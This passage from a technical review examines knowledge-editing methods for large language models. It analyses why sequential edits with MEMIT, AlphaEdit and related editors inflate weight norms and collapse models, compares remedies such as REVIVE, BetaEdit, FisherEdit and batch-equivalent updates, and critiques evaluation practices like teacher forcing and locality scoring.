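Adding a penalty for earlier keys puts all $t$ keys into the matrix being inverted. Suppose that the keys' average squared component is at least $\alpha > 0$ in every input direction. The matrix's smallest eigenvalue is then at least $\alpha t$, so step $t$ adds at most $ab/(\alpha t)$. The total after $t$ steps is at most $\frac{ab}{\alpha}\left(1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 + \dots + \tfrac1t\right)$, which is no more than $\frac{ab}{\alpha}(1 + \ln t)$.

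For the batch solution, the total change is $R K^T A^{-1}$, where $A$ is the same matrix. The norm of $R$ is at most $b\sqrt t$, that of $K$ is at most $a\sqrt t$, and that of $A^{-1}$ is at most $1/(\alpha t)$. The norm of the total change is therefore at most $ab/\alpha$, which does not depend on $t$.

| How each edit treats earlier ones | Largest possible growth after $t$ edits | Rate |
|---|---|---|
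| Ignores them | $b\,t / (2\sqrt g)$ | Linear |
| Penalises changes at their keys | $(ab/\alpha)(1 + \ln t)$ | Logarithmic |
| Matches the batch solution | $ab/\alpha$ | Constant |

After 10,000 edits, $1 + \ln t$ is about 10, so the logarithmic bound is about ten times the constant one. These are upper bounds, so the actual values may be lower. Liu and colleagues show that each rate can occur, using a one-dimensional example in which every edit has the same key and residual.

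The measured norms followed the same order. Methods that ignored earlier edits made the norm grow rapidly and damaged the model within a few hundred edits. MEMIT with a penalty for earlier keys lasted much longer, but its norm jumped at around 6,000 edits, just as accuracy on a sentiment test dropped sharply. The batch-equivalent version kept the norm close to its starting value for all 10,000 edits.

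The proofs explain less of this than the match suggests, because both assumptions fail in the cases that matter. Edited keys cannot cover every direction until there are at least as many edits as entries in a key. A key in Llama 3 has 14,336 entries, and the experiments stopped at 10,000 edits. With fewer edits than entries, some directions are orthogonal to every edited key, and only the fixed penalty $G$ limits changes along them. Without the coverage assumption, the same algebra gives only a linearly growing upper bound for the method that penalises earlier keys. For the batch solution, it gives a bound of $b\sqrt t/(2\sqrt g)$, which grows with the square root of the number of edits. The measured norms are consistent with such slow growth. In Qwen3-8B, the norm of the lowest edited layer rose from 170 after 1,000 batch-equivalent edits to 212 after 10,000, and it was still rising at the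 end.

The assumption of bounded residuals fails near collapse. Liu and colleagues point out that the limits on keys and residuals can grow with the weights, so an explosion in the norm does not contradict their theorem. For the same reason, the theorem cannot predict the explosion. If the longest possible residual is proportional to the norm of the matrix, each edit multiplies the norm instead of adding to it. This is the feedback loop described earlier, and it makes the linear bound exponential.

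Batch-equivalent editing avoids the problem because it computes every key and residual from the original weights. This may matter more than the difference between the update formulas. If all keys and target vectors were fixed in advance and each residual were measured against the current weights, the method that penalises earlier keys would reproduce the batch solution exactly at every step, by the standard algebra of recursive least squares. In practice, sequential methods compute each key and search for each target in a model that earlier edits have already altered, so distortions from those edits affect every later one.

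### Damage to the dominant directions of the weights

A norm measures how large a change is but not where it goes. Zhang and colleagues therefore looked at the singular value decomposition of the edited matrices:

$$W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^T.$$

Each term multiplies the input's component along $v_i$ by the singular value $\sigma_i$ and outputs the result along $u_i$. The matrix's dominant directions are those with the largest singular values.

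Zhang and colleagues rebuilt feed-forward matrices in Llama 3 from only their largest terms, keeping 5% of the sum of the singular values. The model kept about 62.6% of its original GLUE performance. They conclude that general abilities are concentrated in the dominant directions. Several GLUE tests offer only two answers, so a model that guesses gets about half the questions on those tests right, which makes the 62.6% less striking.

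Their next experiment provides better evidence. They divided the directions into ten groups, each accounting for a tenth of the sum of the singular values, and added random changes of equal Frobenius norm to the input directions of one group at a time. Changes to the most dominant groups sharply reduced GLUE performance, while changes to the weakest three had little or no effect.

Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern when they grouped the output directions and mixed all the input directions together. In that test, the average disturbance should be about the same for every group, so the difference must come from how later layers respond, which the key covariance $C$ does not measure. The experiment has a confounding factor, because a dominant group contains fewer directions than a weak one, so a change of the same norm is more concentrated in it. When the input directions are grouped,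 part of the pattern could also arise because ordinary keys have large components along the dominant directions, so a change there disturbs more values. $C$ would already account for that effect.

Because random changes differ from real edits, Zhang and colleagues also compared the matrix's dominant directions before and after each of the 20 MEMIT rounds. Individual directions gradually turned away from their original positions and were nearly perpendicular to them by round 20. The similarity of the dominant part as a whole stayed near its starting value for longer, then fell sharply after about round 15. The model's performance had begun to fall rapidly after round 10, so the sharpest change in the matrix came after much of the damage.

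The turning could be a side effect of growth. Adding a very large term to a matrix makes that term's directions dominant, even if the original matrix is still intact within the sum. At 53 times its original norm, almost any matrix would appear to have lost its old dominant directions. Zhang and colleagues built a filter that removes the part of each edit that touches those directions, and it greatly delayed collapse. But the filter also limited growth. After 10,000 edits, the norm of the GPT-J layer was 163 with the filter and 20,947 without it, so the result doesn't show whether protecting the directions or limiting the growth delayed collapse.

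### Large relative changes in weak directions

Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, place the weakness somewhere else. They decompose the model's activations instead of its weights. Let $H$ be a matrix whose columns are the hidden vectors for $n$ inputs, with the average vector subtracted. Its singular value $\sigma_k$ measures how much the activations vary along direction $u_k$. Across the inputs, the typical size of the signal in that direction is $\sigma_k/\sqrt n$. If an edit changes the activation along $u_k$ by $c_k$, the relative change is

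$$R_k = \frac{|c_k|}{\sigma_k / \sqrt n} = \frac{\sqrt n\,|c_k|}{\sigma_k}.$$

A value above one means that the edit has moved the activation by more than its usual variation in that direction. For a given $c_k$, the relative change is largest where $\sigma_k$ is smallest. In layer 30 of Llama 3.1, the largest singular value was more than 100 million times the smallest, so a tiny change can be large relative to the usual variation in the weakest direction. Ren and colleagues found that the relative changes after 1,000 MEMIT edits were largest in the weak directions, as the formula implies.

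A large $R$ doesn't prove harm, because $R$ compares the change with the usual signal and doesn't measure how later layers respond to it. Suppose a hidden vector has a length of 10 and its typical component in one weak direction is 0.001. If an edit changes that component by 0.01, $R$ is 10, but the vector has moved by only 0.1% of its length. A later layer with ordinary weights will hardly respond. The change matters only if some later computation strongly amplifies that direction.

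Ren and colleagues write that a large $R$ indicates a structural risk and does not directly imply failure. Their measurements support this, since even a single edit often pushed $R$ above one in many directions, and single edits rarely ruin a model. The extreme ratios are also less informative than they look, because single-precision arithmetic cannot normally resolve a ratio of 100 million, so the smallest singular values may partly be rounding error. In the measured layers nearer to the ones that MEMIT edits, the activations are not especially flattened. In layer 5, they effectively used an estimated 3,249 of 4,096 dimensions.

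Ren and colleagues derive a relative change that grows linearly with the number of sequential edits. This holds only if every edit pushes the activation the same way along the weak direction. The sum of unrelated pushes would grow only with the square root of the number of edits, as interference between overlapping keys does. The derivation also assumes the directions stay fixed, but Ren and colleagues found that the weak ones drift quickly as edits accumulate.

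To connect $R$ with behaviour, they compared its median with test scores at successive points in editing sequences. The rank correlation between $R$ and efficacy was −0.96 for MEMIT and −0.86 for ROME. This is weak evidence of causation, because damage and $R$ both increase with the number of edits, and anything else that increases steadily would correlate with the damage just as well. AlphaEdit is a more useful test because its performance declines much more slowly. For AlphaEdit, the correlation between $R$ and efficacy was −0.20, and none of the correlations between $R$ and the four measures was statistically significant.

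### Whether growth causes the collapse

A growing norm accompanies collapse in all these studies, but only an experiment that controls the norm can show whether it is a cause. Liu, Zhu and colleagues came close to this by fixing the length of the target vectors. They made 1,000 trial edits on the unedited model to find the typical target length, then rescaled every new target in the real sequence to that length without changing its direction. This reverses the feedback because the values the matrix returns get longer as it grows, while the targets stay the same length. Once the old value is longer than the target, an edit shrinks the matrix.

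They then edited Llama 3 one CounterFact fact at a time. They defined collapse as the first checkpoint at which the harmonic mean of efficacy, generalisation and locality was 60% or lower. Since a model producing noise scores about 50%, this threshold marks nearly complete failure. With MEMIT, rescaling suppressed the norm's explosive growth and delayed collapse from 400 edits to 1,500. With AlphaEdit, the model collapsed at 4,000 edits without rescaling, but with rescaling it did not collapse in a sequence of 20,877 edits.

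Weaker edits do not seem to explain the delay. When Liu, Zhu and colleagues made 1,000 separate single edits, each to a fresh copy of the model, rescaling left MEMIT's efficacy unchanged and raised its generalisation by 1.8 percentage points. They also recorded activations in the edited layer for 1,000 prompts unrelated to the edits. After 500 ordinary MEMIT edits, these activations had spread out and moved far from their original range, but with rescaled targets they stayed close to it. Later layers were never trained on such activations, which plausibly explains how large weights lead to broken text.

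The China edit is independent evidence that the size of an update alone can be enough to ruin a model. The faulty and repaired versions of ROME change the matrix along the same input direction, $\bar k^T C^{-1}$. Their updates differ mainly in size, with the faulty one about a thousand times larger, and only the faulty one ruins the model.

Norm growth is therefore very likely a cause of collapse, but not the only one, because MEMIT still failed at 1,500 edits after rescaling had removed the explosion. The norm is also a poor measure of how close a model is to failing, since Zhang and colleagues found that changes of equal norm can be harmless or disastrous depending on their direction. A better measure would be the disturbance, $\mathrm{tr}(\Delta C \Delta^T)$, where $\Delta$ is the total change from the original weights. Liu and colleagues tracked essentially this quantity, and it ranked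 the methods in the same order as the norm.

Keeping the norm steady also doesn't preserve the matrix's contents. In the simplified formula with $C$ replaced by the identity, each exact edit overwrites the part of the matrix that responds to one key. If the keys were all perpendicular and every target were as long as the value it replaced, the norm would never change, but 16,384 such edits to a layer of GPT-J would overwrite the entire original matrix.

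## Methods that delay collapse and how far they work

### Trimming the update afterwards

RECT and PRUNE, two early remedies for collapse, trim the update that the editing formula produces without changing the formula. RECT sets the smallest entries of the update to zero. PRUNE limits the condition number of the edited matrix, the ratio of its largest singular value to its smallest. Two later methods also trim the update. AdaEdit drops its weakest singular components, and SPHERE removes the part that would change the main directions of the original weights.

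RECT seems poorly suited to delaying collapse if growing weights are the cause. When MEMIT enlarged the norm of a GPT-J layer almost 200-fold, most of the growth was in a small share of the entries. RECT keeps the large entries of each update and discards the small ones, which contribute least to the norm.

Liu and colleagues applied all four methods to Llama 3, editing one fact at a time with a version of AlphaEdit that lacked the penalty on earlier edits. They varied the strength of each method from no trimming to removing the whole update. Trimming delayed collapse by only a few hundred edits, and stronger trimming weakened the edits. Trimming added little when the penalty was restored. This fits their growth bounds, since shortening every update lowers the total change without altering how it grows with the number of edits.

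The benefit of these methods mostly disappears over long runs. Zhang and colleagues made 10,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3 in batches of 100. Efficacy was 60.2% with RECT, 60.0% with PRUNE and 62.3% with plain MEMIT, under the comparison rule, by which a model producing noise scores about 50%. All three scored below 0.1% on ZsRE. The one exception was GPT-J, where RECT still had a ZsRE efficacy of 23.6%, compared with 0.1% for MEMIT.

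RECT also did badly in a much shorter test. After 1,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3, Yang and colleagues measured an efficacy of 33.9% and a locality of 70.1%. Locality here is the share of prompts about neighbouring, unedited subjects on which the model gives the old answer a higher probability than the new one. The model therefore favoured the new answer on 29.9% of these prompts, only slightly less often than on the edited ones. When efficacy and locality on CounterFact add up to about 100%, the model favours the new answer about equally often for edited subjects and their neighbours, so a fairly high locality score is not evidence that the method works.

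### Filtering out the dominant directions

REVIVE, the filter that Zhang and colleagues built to protect a matrix's dominant directions, removes a different part of the update. Let the columns of $U_k$ and $V_k$ be the $k$ most dominant output and input directions of the original matrix, where $k$ is the smallest number of directions whose singular values make up a chosen share of the total. REVIVE replaces each update $\Delta$ with

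$$\Delta_{\text{safe}} = (I - U_k U_k^T)\,\Delta\,(I - V_k V_k^T).$$

This filter removes every component of the update that reads from a dominant input direction or writes to a dominant output direction. It depends only on the original weights, so an editor computes it once and needs no sample of ordinary text. The rest of the update does not compensate for the removed part, so an edit can fall short of the value the formula gave it.

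Zhang and colleagues added the filter to existing methods and repeated the 10,000 edits to Llama 3. Each cell gives the score without REVIVE, then with it.

| Method | CounterFact generalisation | CounterFact locality | ZsRE efficacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 55.0% → 84.6% | 48.1% → 62.2% | 0.1% → 83.5% |
| RECT | 54.9% → 80.0% | 50.6% → 63.1% | 0.0% → 84.2% |
| PRUNE | 55.7% → 69.5% | 48.6% → 54.8% | 0.0% → 56.6% |
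| AlphaEdit | 56.9% → 90.1% | 52.3% → 60.2% | 90.6% → 93.4% |

The filter turned failed runs into working ones. Once it was in place, RECT's trimming made little difference, and PRUNE's made the results clearly worse. Without the filter, AlphaEdit's results also depended heavily on the dataset. They were close to noise on CounterFact, but the method kept 90.6% of its ZsRE edits. The model probably already stores some of ZsRE's true facts in part, so those edits need smaller changes.

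The filter also preserved general ability. Models edited with MEMIT and RECT scored near zero on the GLUE language-understanding tests after 3,000 edits, and those edited with AlphaEdit collapsed after 8,000. With the filter, models kept an average of 86.3% of their original GLUE performance after 10,000 edits. The results depended little on the share of the singular values that the filter protected, so users do not need to tune that share closely.

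Neighbouring facts fared worse. The unedited model preferred the correct answer for 89.7% of neighbouring subjects, but after 10,000 edits no method in the table exceeded 63.1%, even with REVIVE. Protecting the directions that general language ability depends on evidently does not stop edits from changing neighbouring facts. Zhang and colleagues also ran 20,000 edits and report average gains of 75.1% in efficacy and 53.1% in fluency, but they measured these gains against methods that had already failed, so the figures make the edited models look better than they were.

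### Leakage through AlphaEdit's projection

AlphaEdit is meant to leave the values of preserved keys unchanged, but its null space is only approximate. *BetaEdit* (Liu, Liu and Li, 2026) measures the resulting leakage as $\lVert \Delta K_0 \rVert$, where $K_0$ holds the preserved keys and $\Delta$ is the total weight change so far. The square of this leakage is the disturbance multiplied by the number of preserved keys. Over 2,000 sequential edits to Llama 3, AlphaEdit's leakage kept growing and often exceeded MEMIT's.

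AlphaEdit penalizes all directions below the cutoff equally, so a direction just under it can change a lot, which helps explain this result. AlphaEdit still tends to outlast MEMIT, so leakage alone cannot determine when a model fails.

BetaEdit puts MEMIT's preservation term back inside AlphaEdit's formula:

$$\Delta = R K_1^T P\left(\mu I + (K_1 K_1^T + K_p K_p^T + \lambda C)P\right)^{-1}.$$

BetaEdit also recomputes the projector $P$ periodically, for example every 1,000 edits, from the preserved keys and all the edited keys. New edits then avoid directions that earlier edits used heavily, but the space open to new edits shrinks as the sequence gets longer. Liu, Liu and Li report that BetaEdit still worked after 10,000 sequential edits on Qwen3-4B, GPT-J and Llama 3, where earlier editors mostly had near-zero efficacy and had lost their general abilities.

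They also asked why penalising changes at earlier keys protects general ability, when the penalty's stated purpose is only to protect earlier edits. They proved that the penalty makes the total weight change smaller, but the proof assumes that no two updates point in partly opposite directions, which real sequences of edits can easily violate.

The control experiments are more convincing. One doubled MEMIT's preservation weight to 30,000, another kept the penalty but replaced the keys of earlier edits with randomly chosen subject keys, and a third used RECT. All three slowed the growth of the weights somewhat but noticeably reduced efficacy. It therefore matters that the penalty applies to the keys that earlier edits used, and a stronger penalty is not enough by itself.

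LOKI, a method by Eskandar and colleagues, gets around the missing null space by using the null space of the weight matrix instead. The second feed-forward matrix in Llama 3 has 14,336 inputs and 4,096 outputs, so at least 10,240 input directions have no effect on its output. LOKI confines its edits to those directions. It therefore doesn't need key statistics, which took Eskandar and colleagues about 56 hours to collect for Llama 3 on one A100 processor.

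However, the protection is weaker than the name suggests. Their theorem is that any direction unused by the training keys is also in the null space of the weights. Preserving existing outputs would require the converse, that any direction in the null space of the weights is unused by the training keys. An ordinary key can have a large component along a direction that the original matrix maps to zero, and an edit along that direction changes the output for that key.

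### How much the projector contributes

Yang and colleagues tested which component of AlphaEdit preserves the model's existing knowledge. Its default projector in Llama 3 is almost the identity matrix, so they removed it and kept everything else. Efficacy, generalisation and locality barely changed across most of the range of regularisation strengths they tried.

Without the projector, AlphaEdit's objective is simply

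$$\lVert \Delta K_1 - R \rVert^2 + \lVert \Delta K_p \rVert^2 + \mu \lVert \Delta \rVert^2.$$

The last term is ordinary ridge regularisation, a uniform penalty on the size of the update. With $\mu$ at $10^{-5}$, the edits became unstable and all three scores collapsed. Raising $\mu$ to 10 restored most of the performance. Yang and colleagues conclude that AlphaEdit's robustness comes mainly from this penalty.

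Lowering the cutoff so that the projector removed more directions improved locality, but efficacy and generalisation dropped sharply. The removed directions evidently carry information that the edit needs as well as information about other facts, as one would expect if the Eiffel Tower and the Louvre have similar keys.

Removing the projector could harm general writing, because the few dozen directions it removes are the ones ordinary text uses most. The ablation might not show this harm, since all three scores come from short prompts about named subjects. But even with the projector, AlphaEdit's scores on HumanEval, a programming test, and GPQA, a set of hard science questions, had fallen noticeably after 1,000 edits.

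### Weighting the penalty by importance

FisherEdit, the method that Yang and colleagues propose, replaces the uniform penalty with one that charges more for changing important weights:

$$\lVert \Delta K_1 - R \rVert^2 + \lVert \Delta K_p \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{i,j} F_{ij}\,\Delta_{ij}^2.$$

$F_{ij}$ is the average squared gradient of the model's loss with respect to the weight $W_{ij}$. Yang and colleagues estimate it from 1,000 questions in MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The choice of $F$ comes from expanding the change in the model's predictions, measured by KL divergence, around the original weights. The first-order term is zero because the divergence is at its minimum when $\Delta = 0$. The second-order term is a quadratic form in the Fisher information matrix, and $F$ estimates its diagonal.

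For a single token with key $x$, the gradient with respect to $W_{ij}$ is $g_i x_j$, where $g_i$ measures how sensitive the loss is to output $i$. The squared gradient is $g_i^2 x_j^2$, so the penalty depends on both how strongly ordinary text activates an input and how sensitive the rest of the network is to an output. The key covariance $C$ contains only the input information, but it captures correlations between inputs, which the diagonal approximation ignores.

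The objective still has a closed-form solution, but each row of the matrix needs its own inverse because its weights differ in importance. With $e_i$ and $\delta_i$ as the $i$-th rows of $R$ and $\Delta$, and $D_i$ as the diagonal matrix of that row's importances,

$$\delta_i = e_i K_1^T\left(K_1K_1^T + K_pK_p^T + \lambda D_i\right)^{-1}.$$

After 1,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3, FisherEdit's locality was 75.7%, compared with 73.3% for AlphaEdit, and its generalisation was 0.8 percentage points higher. Generalisation improved most on Qwen2.5-7B, from 64.2% to 71.1%. Llama 3's perplexity on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, rose only from 10.8 after 200 edits to 11.1 after 1,000, and its scores on six general tests stayed stable.

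Setting every importance to one turns FisherEdit into AlphaEdit without a projector, apart from the choice of penalty strength, so it provides a check on the projector ablation. This version averaged 87.7% over the three editing scores, the same as AlphaEdit. Its locality was 72.2%, about one point below AlphaEdit's and more than three points below FisherEdit's. Random importances lowered all three scores, so the estimated values are informative, though their benefit is modest.

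Yang and colleagues tested FisherEdit on up to 1,000 edits, so we can't assume it lasts as long as the methods tested on 10,000. Their efficient solver uses a matrix whose width is the number of current and past edits. Part of the computation grows with the cube of that number, so with ten times as many edits, this part of each update would take up to 1,000 times as much computation. The solver stops saving computation once there are about as many edits as entries in a key.

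### AlphaEdit beyond 2,000 edits

*Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* extended AlphaEdit's published tests from 3,000 edits to 10,000. At 2,000 edits, its CounterFact scores for efficacy, generalisation and locality closely matched the published ones on all three original models. Results beyond 2,000 edits were much less consistent.

| Model | Efficacy at 2,000 | at 5,000 | at 10,000 | Fluency at 2,000 | at 5,000 | at 10,000 |
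|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 99.3% | 49.0% | 69.4% | 569 | 324 | 534 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 97.5% | 48.2% | 47.5% | 483 | 320 | 321 |
| GPT-2 XL | 99.5% | 49.2% | 48.5% | 547 | 364 | 361 |
| GPT-J | 99.8% | 48.3% | 97.8% | 522 | 312 | 533 |

GPT-J's recovery is odd. About 2,600 edits failed the efficacy test after 5,000 edits, but only about 220 failed after 10,000. If the longer run began with the same 5,000 edits, well over 2,000 failed edits must have started working again, although AlphaEdit has no term that restores a lost edit. The study suggests that edits may fill the available null space at around 5,000, but that would not explain why fewer edits failed after another 5,000. The study does not establish whether the recovery is real or a fault in the evaluation.

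Other evidence points to the 5,000-edit scores as the faulty ones. Zhang and colleagues also made 10,000 AlphaEdit edits to GPT-J in batches of 100, and measured 86.8% generalisation and 60.8% locality. The reproducibility study's scores were 89.7% and 62.2%. For Llama-3-8B, the two groups' scores at 10,000 edits were also within four percentage points of each other. But after 5,000 edits, all four models in the reproducibility study scored almost exactly at chance, although Llama-3-8B was still doing fairly well on general tests at about that point. A problem shared by the 5,000-edit runs would explain this better than a collapse that later reversed in some models.

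The decline in general ability is clearer. Llama-3-8B's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell on MMLU from about 0.6 to about 0.1 by 10,000 edits. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, its score fell from above 0.8 to below 0.1, with a sharp drop after about 5,000 edits. These scores are lower than random guessing would give. A model that always chose the same one of MMLU's four options would score 0.1 if the F1 is averaged over the options, so the edited model's answers may no longer have depended on the questions. GPT-J declined less on BoolQ, and its scores on several other tests were low from the start, so they had little room to fall.

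The study also used XSTest to measure how edits unrelated to safety affected refusals. The test mixes unsafe requests, which a model should refuse, with harmless ones that sound unsafe, which it should answer. Llama-3-8B started with the best score of the four models and kept it until about 5,000 edits, then dropped sharply to the others' level.

This result is worrying for anyone who wants to edit a deployed model, but it doesn't show that editing affects refusals in particular. The score fell at about the same stage as the BoolQ score, so the model may have lost the ability to understand requests or write sensible replies. The score also doesn't distinguish between answering unsafe requests and refusing harmless ones. The other three models' scores were nearly constant, but this is weak evidence of robustness because GPT-2 XL and GPT-J never had safety training and so had no calibrated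 refusals to damage.

The edited models produced incoherent text, which remains unexplained and casts doubt even on the good results at 2,000 edits. One symptom is a low consistency score, a measure of how closely generated text resembles reference text that fits the new fact. For edited Llama-3-8B, the AlphaEdit paper reports 32.4, but the study measured 3.4. The study also measured only 3.6 before any edits, while Zhang and colleagues found 24.2 for an unedited Llama 3, so some of the discrepancy must come from the measurement. Until someone separates measurement faults from real damage, high efficacy after 2,000 AlphaEdit edits should not count as evidence that the model can still write normally.

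These runs were also less demanding tests than the edit counts suggest, because 10,000 edits in batches of 100 change the weights only 100 times. When Liu and colleagues applied AlphaEdit one fact at a time, it failed after 2,000 edits.

### Reproducing the batch solution at every step

Batch editing handles 10,000 facts far better than sequential editing does, so one remedy is to make the sequential result equal the batch result. Liu and colleagues derived an update that does this. For the first $j$ edits, MEMIT's batch solution is $\Delta_j = B_j A_j^{-1}$, with

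$$A_j = \lambda C + \sum_{i=1}^{j} k_i k_i^T, \qquad B_j = \sum_{i=1}^{j} r_i k_i^T.$$

Every residual $r_i$ is the target minus the value that the original weights return. A new edit adds $k_{j+1}k_{j+1}^T$ to $A$ and $r_{j+1}k_{j+1}^T$ to $B$. Since $B_j = \Delta_j A_j$,

$$\Delta_{j+1}A_{j+1} = \Delta_j\left(A_{j+1} - k_{j+1}k_{j+1}^T\right) + r_{j+1}k_{j+1}^T,$$

and multiplying by the inverse of $A_{j+1}$ gives

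$$\Delta_{j+1} = \Delta_j + \left(r_{j+1} - \Delta_j k_{j+1}\right)k_{j+1}^T A_{j+1}^{-1}.$$

The bracket contains the part of the new residual that earlier edits have not already supplied. Suppose each key has one entry, $\lambda C = 1$, and two edits both have a key of 1 and a residual $r$. The first update is $r/2$. The second adds a third of the remaining $r/2$, for a total of $2r/3$, the same as solving for both edits together. Without the correction in the bracket, the total would be $5r/6$ after two edits and would exceed $r$ after a third such edit.

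The method stores only sums, so its memory use does not grow with the number of edits. The same derivation works for AlphaEdit and the stabilised form of EMMET.

Liu and colleagues tested the MEMIT version on Qwen3-8B with 10,000 CounterFact edits, applied one at a time. An edit counted as a success on efficacy or generalisation only if the new answer was the model's top output.

| Edits | Efficacy | Generalisation | Locality | MMLU | Sentiment (SST) | Inference (NLI) |
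|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 98.8% | 54.4% | 11.3% | 72.5% | 83.0% | 83.5% |
| 5,000 | 95.7% | 51.6% | 9.9% | 72.5% | 84.0% | 83.0% |
| 10,000 | 91.3% | 49.0% | 8.8% | 70.5% | 81.5% | 80.5% |

General ability barely changed. The MMLU score fell from 72.5% to 70.5%, which could be chance. All the general test scores are multiples of half a percentage point, which suggests that each test used 200 questions, and a sample that small gives the MMLU score a standard error of about three points. The weakness is generalisation, since almost half of the reworded prompts did not produce the new answer after 1,000 edits.

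Other methods designed for long sequences did worse than the batch-equivalent method on CounterFact in the same one-at-a-time setting. After 6,000 edits to Llama 3, the batch-equivalent method had an efficacy of 96.4%, compared with 64.6% for HSE, which takes the keys of earlier edits into account when choosing each new residual. SimIE, an earlier attempt to approximate an ideal editor, had fallen to zero. On ZsRE, HSE and the batch-equivalent method both scored about 98%.

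### What the low locality scores mean

Locality was 8.8% and the MMLU score was 70.5%, but most of locality's shortfall from 100% existed before any editing, as in the batch tests on Llama 3. The locality test evidently compares the model's top output with the answer recorded in the dataset, not with the unedited model's output. Liu, Liu and Li give a direct baseline for a related model, unedited Qwen3-4B, which scored between 13.9% and 15.0%.

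A model can encode the fact that the Louvre is in Paris and still continue the sentence with a different word, such as "the", but a drop in the score can still indicate damage. The score fell from 11.3% to 8.8% between 1,000 and 10,000 edits, a loss of more than a fifth of the prompts the model had been getting right. If unedited Qwen3-8B scores about 14%, like the smaller model, the total loss is over a third. MMLU scores did not reflect this loss because few MMLU questions concern the neighbours of edited subjects.

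### When the equivalence holds

The equivalence requires the keys and residuals to stay fixed, so the editor must keep a copy of the original model and compute every new key and target vector from it. It also requires a single edited layer, or several layers with independent objectives. MEMIT's usual scheme doesn't meet this second condition, because an edit to layer 4 changes the keys at layer 5.

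The update can still work when the condition is broken. Liu and colleagues applied it to MEMIT's usual multi-layer scheme on Qwen3-8B. With target vectors computed from the original model, efficacy after 10,000 CounterFact edits was 89.7%, compared with 92.1% for a true batch. Computing each target from the already edited model raised efficacy to 93.8%. On ZsRE, this method reached 98.3%, compared with 91.3% for the batch. Fresh targets let each new edit correct for changes made by earlier edits. The batch solution is optimal for one particular least-squares problem, but that doesn't guarantee the best-edited model.

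Rounding errors make algebraically equivalent implementations differ in accuracy. The fastest one updates the inverse of $A$ recursively instead of recomputing it, and completed 10,000 edits to Llama 3 in about nine hours, compared with 16 for ordinary sequential MEMIT. On Qwen3-8B, its efficacy at 10,000 edits was 81.2%. The 91.3% in the table comes from the slower method of recomputing $B_jA_j^{-1}$ from the original weights at each step. An editor could add each new fact to the two sums and solve for the weights only when releasing a new version of the model.

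The need for a common model state also arises when several organisations edit the same model separately. In *FedAlphaEdit*, Sugawara and Okada (2026) merged AlphaEdit updates using weights designed for MEMIT. With 5,000 edits to GPT-2 XL, efficacy was 79.7%, compared with 97.1% when one party made all the edits. Up to 14% of the merged update lay outside the null space. Weights that match AlphaEdit's own formula repaired most of the damage. They reproduce centralised editing exactly only if every party reads its keys from the same model state, and this condition again fails when edits to lower layers change the keys in higher layers.

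If a fact changes twice, as when a country gets one new prime minister and later another, both edits share a key, so the batch solution mixes the two instead of replacing the first. Because $A$ and $B$ are sums, an editor who has kept the old key and residual can subtract their contributions before adding the new ones, but this requires a record of every edit that might need revising.

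## Rewording, negation and other languages

Many tests of edited models supply part of the answer through teacher forcing. As *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) defines it, the testing program appends the correct answer to the question, runs the model once and reads its prediction at each position in the answer. For example, an edit might be meant to make the model name Horacio Coppola as the husband of Grete Stern. If the model's first word is "Pablo", in ordinary use it would have to continue from there. The testing program instead feeds it "Horacio" before checking the next word, so predicting "Coppola" counts as a partial success.

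### Scores in free generation

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, measured how much editing scores depend on such help. They built QAEdit, a set of 19,249 questions from three ordinary question-answering datasets, and edited only the questions that a model had got wrong. Each edit started from the original weights, so damage from earlier edits could not accumulate. Their stricter test puts an instruction before the question, lets the model write until it produces a stop mark such as a full stop, and has another language model judge the answer. On this test, six editing methods averaged 38.5% with Llama-2-7B-chat, where the usual test had suggested about 96%.

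That average understates how well closed-form edits perform because it includes GRACE and WISE, which store edits in added modules and scored 1.2% and 21.6%. The closed-form methods R-ROME (the repaired version of ROME) and MEMIT scored 58.5% and 55.2%. On Llama-3-8B, they scored 69.1% and 64.9%, compared with 98.7% and 96.7% under the usual test.

Yang, Sun and colleagues then changed one part of the test at a time, using 3,000 questions and Llama-3-8B.

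| Change to the test | R-ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher forcing → free generation, question only | 98.5% → 96.7% | 96.5% → 92.9% |
| Teacher forcing → free generation, with an instruction | 93.0% → 85.1% | 90.7% → 78.6% |
| Counting matching tokens → judging the whole answer | 96.7% → 95.4% | 92.9% → 88.6% |
| Cutting the output at the correct length → letting the model stop by itself | 95.4% → 47.8% | 88.6% → 46.1% |

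Teacher forcing affects the scores, especially when the test prompt differs from the edit prompt, but how generation stops affects them far more. The edited models often gave the right answer and kept writing. One kept repeating "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen", and another contradicted itself with "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd". A likely cause is the search for the target vector, which rewards only the answer's tokens. Some of the loss may be unrelated to editing, because Llama-3-8B was not trained to answer a question and then stop. The comparison includes no unedited model to show how often it would keep writing anyway. Adding an instruction raised R-ROME's score with free stopping from 47.8% to 55.6%.

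Large batches of edits score poorly on the same test. A single batch of 1,000 MEMIT edits to Llama-3-8B scored below 30%. Dai and colleagues had measured a much higher score on a similar model after ten times as many edits.

### Facts the model first gets wrong

Scores also look high because models already answer many of the benchmark questions correctly before any edit. In *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that unedited Llama-2-7B correctly answered 37.5% of ZsRE questions and 61.4% of WikiBio questions. Their benchmark, HalluEditBench, includes only questions that the model answered wrongly before editing. They turned facts from the Wikidata database into questions, collected more than 12,000 that each of three models answered wrongly, and edited a sample of about 2,000 per model.

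Efficacy before editing is therefore zero, and every success is a real correction. FT-M, a form of fine-tuning, scored almost 100% on the older datasets but only about 60% on this one, with both Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B. MEMIT's score dropped by a similar amount. ROME generally did better than MEMIT, but neither did as well as stating the new fact in the prompt.

HalluEditBench also tests each fact with reworded, yes-or-no, multiple-choice and reversed questions. The unedited models answered some of these correctly despite failing the original question. Editing the weights raised the average across all question forms only slightly, and sometimes lowered it. An edit can evidently correct the answer to the original question while barely improving answers to the other forms. Reversed questions are a special case because they start from the answer. For example, "Which company employs Jakub Pachocki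 as chief scientist?" doesn't contain the name "OpenAI", so the edited key doesn't occur.

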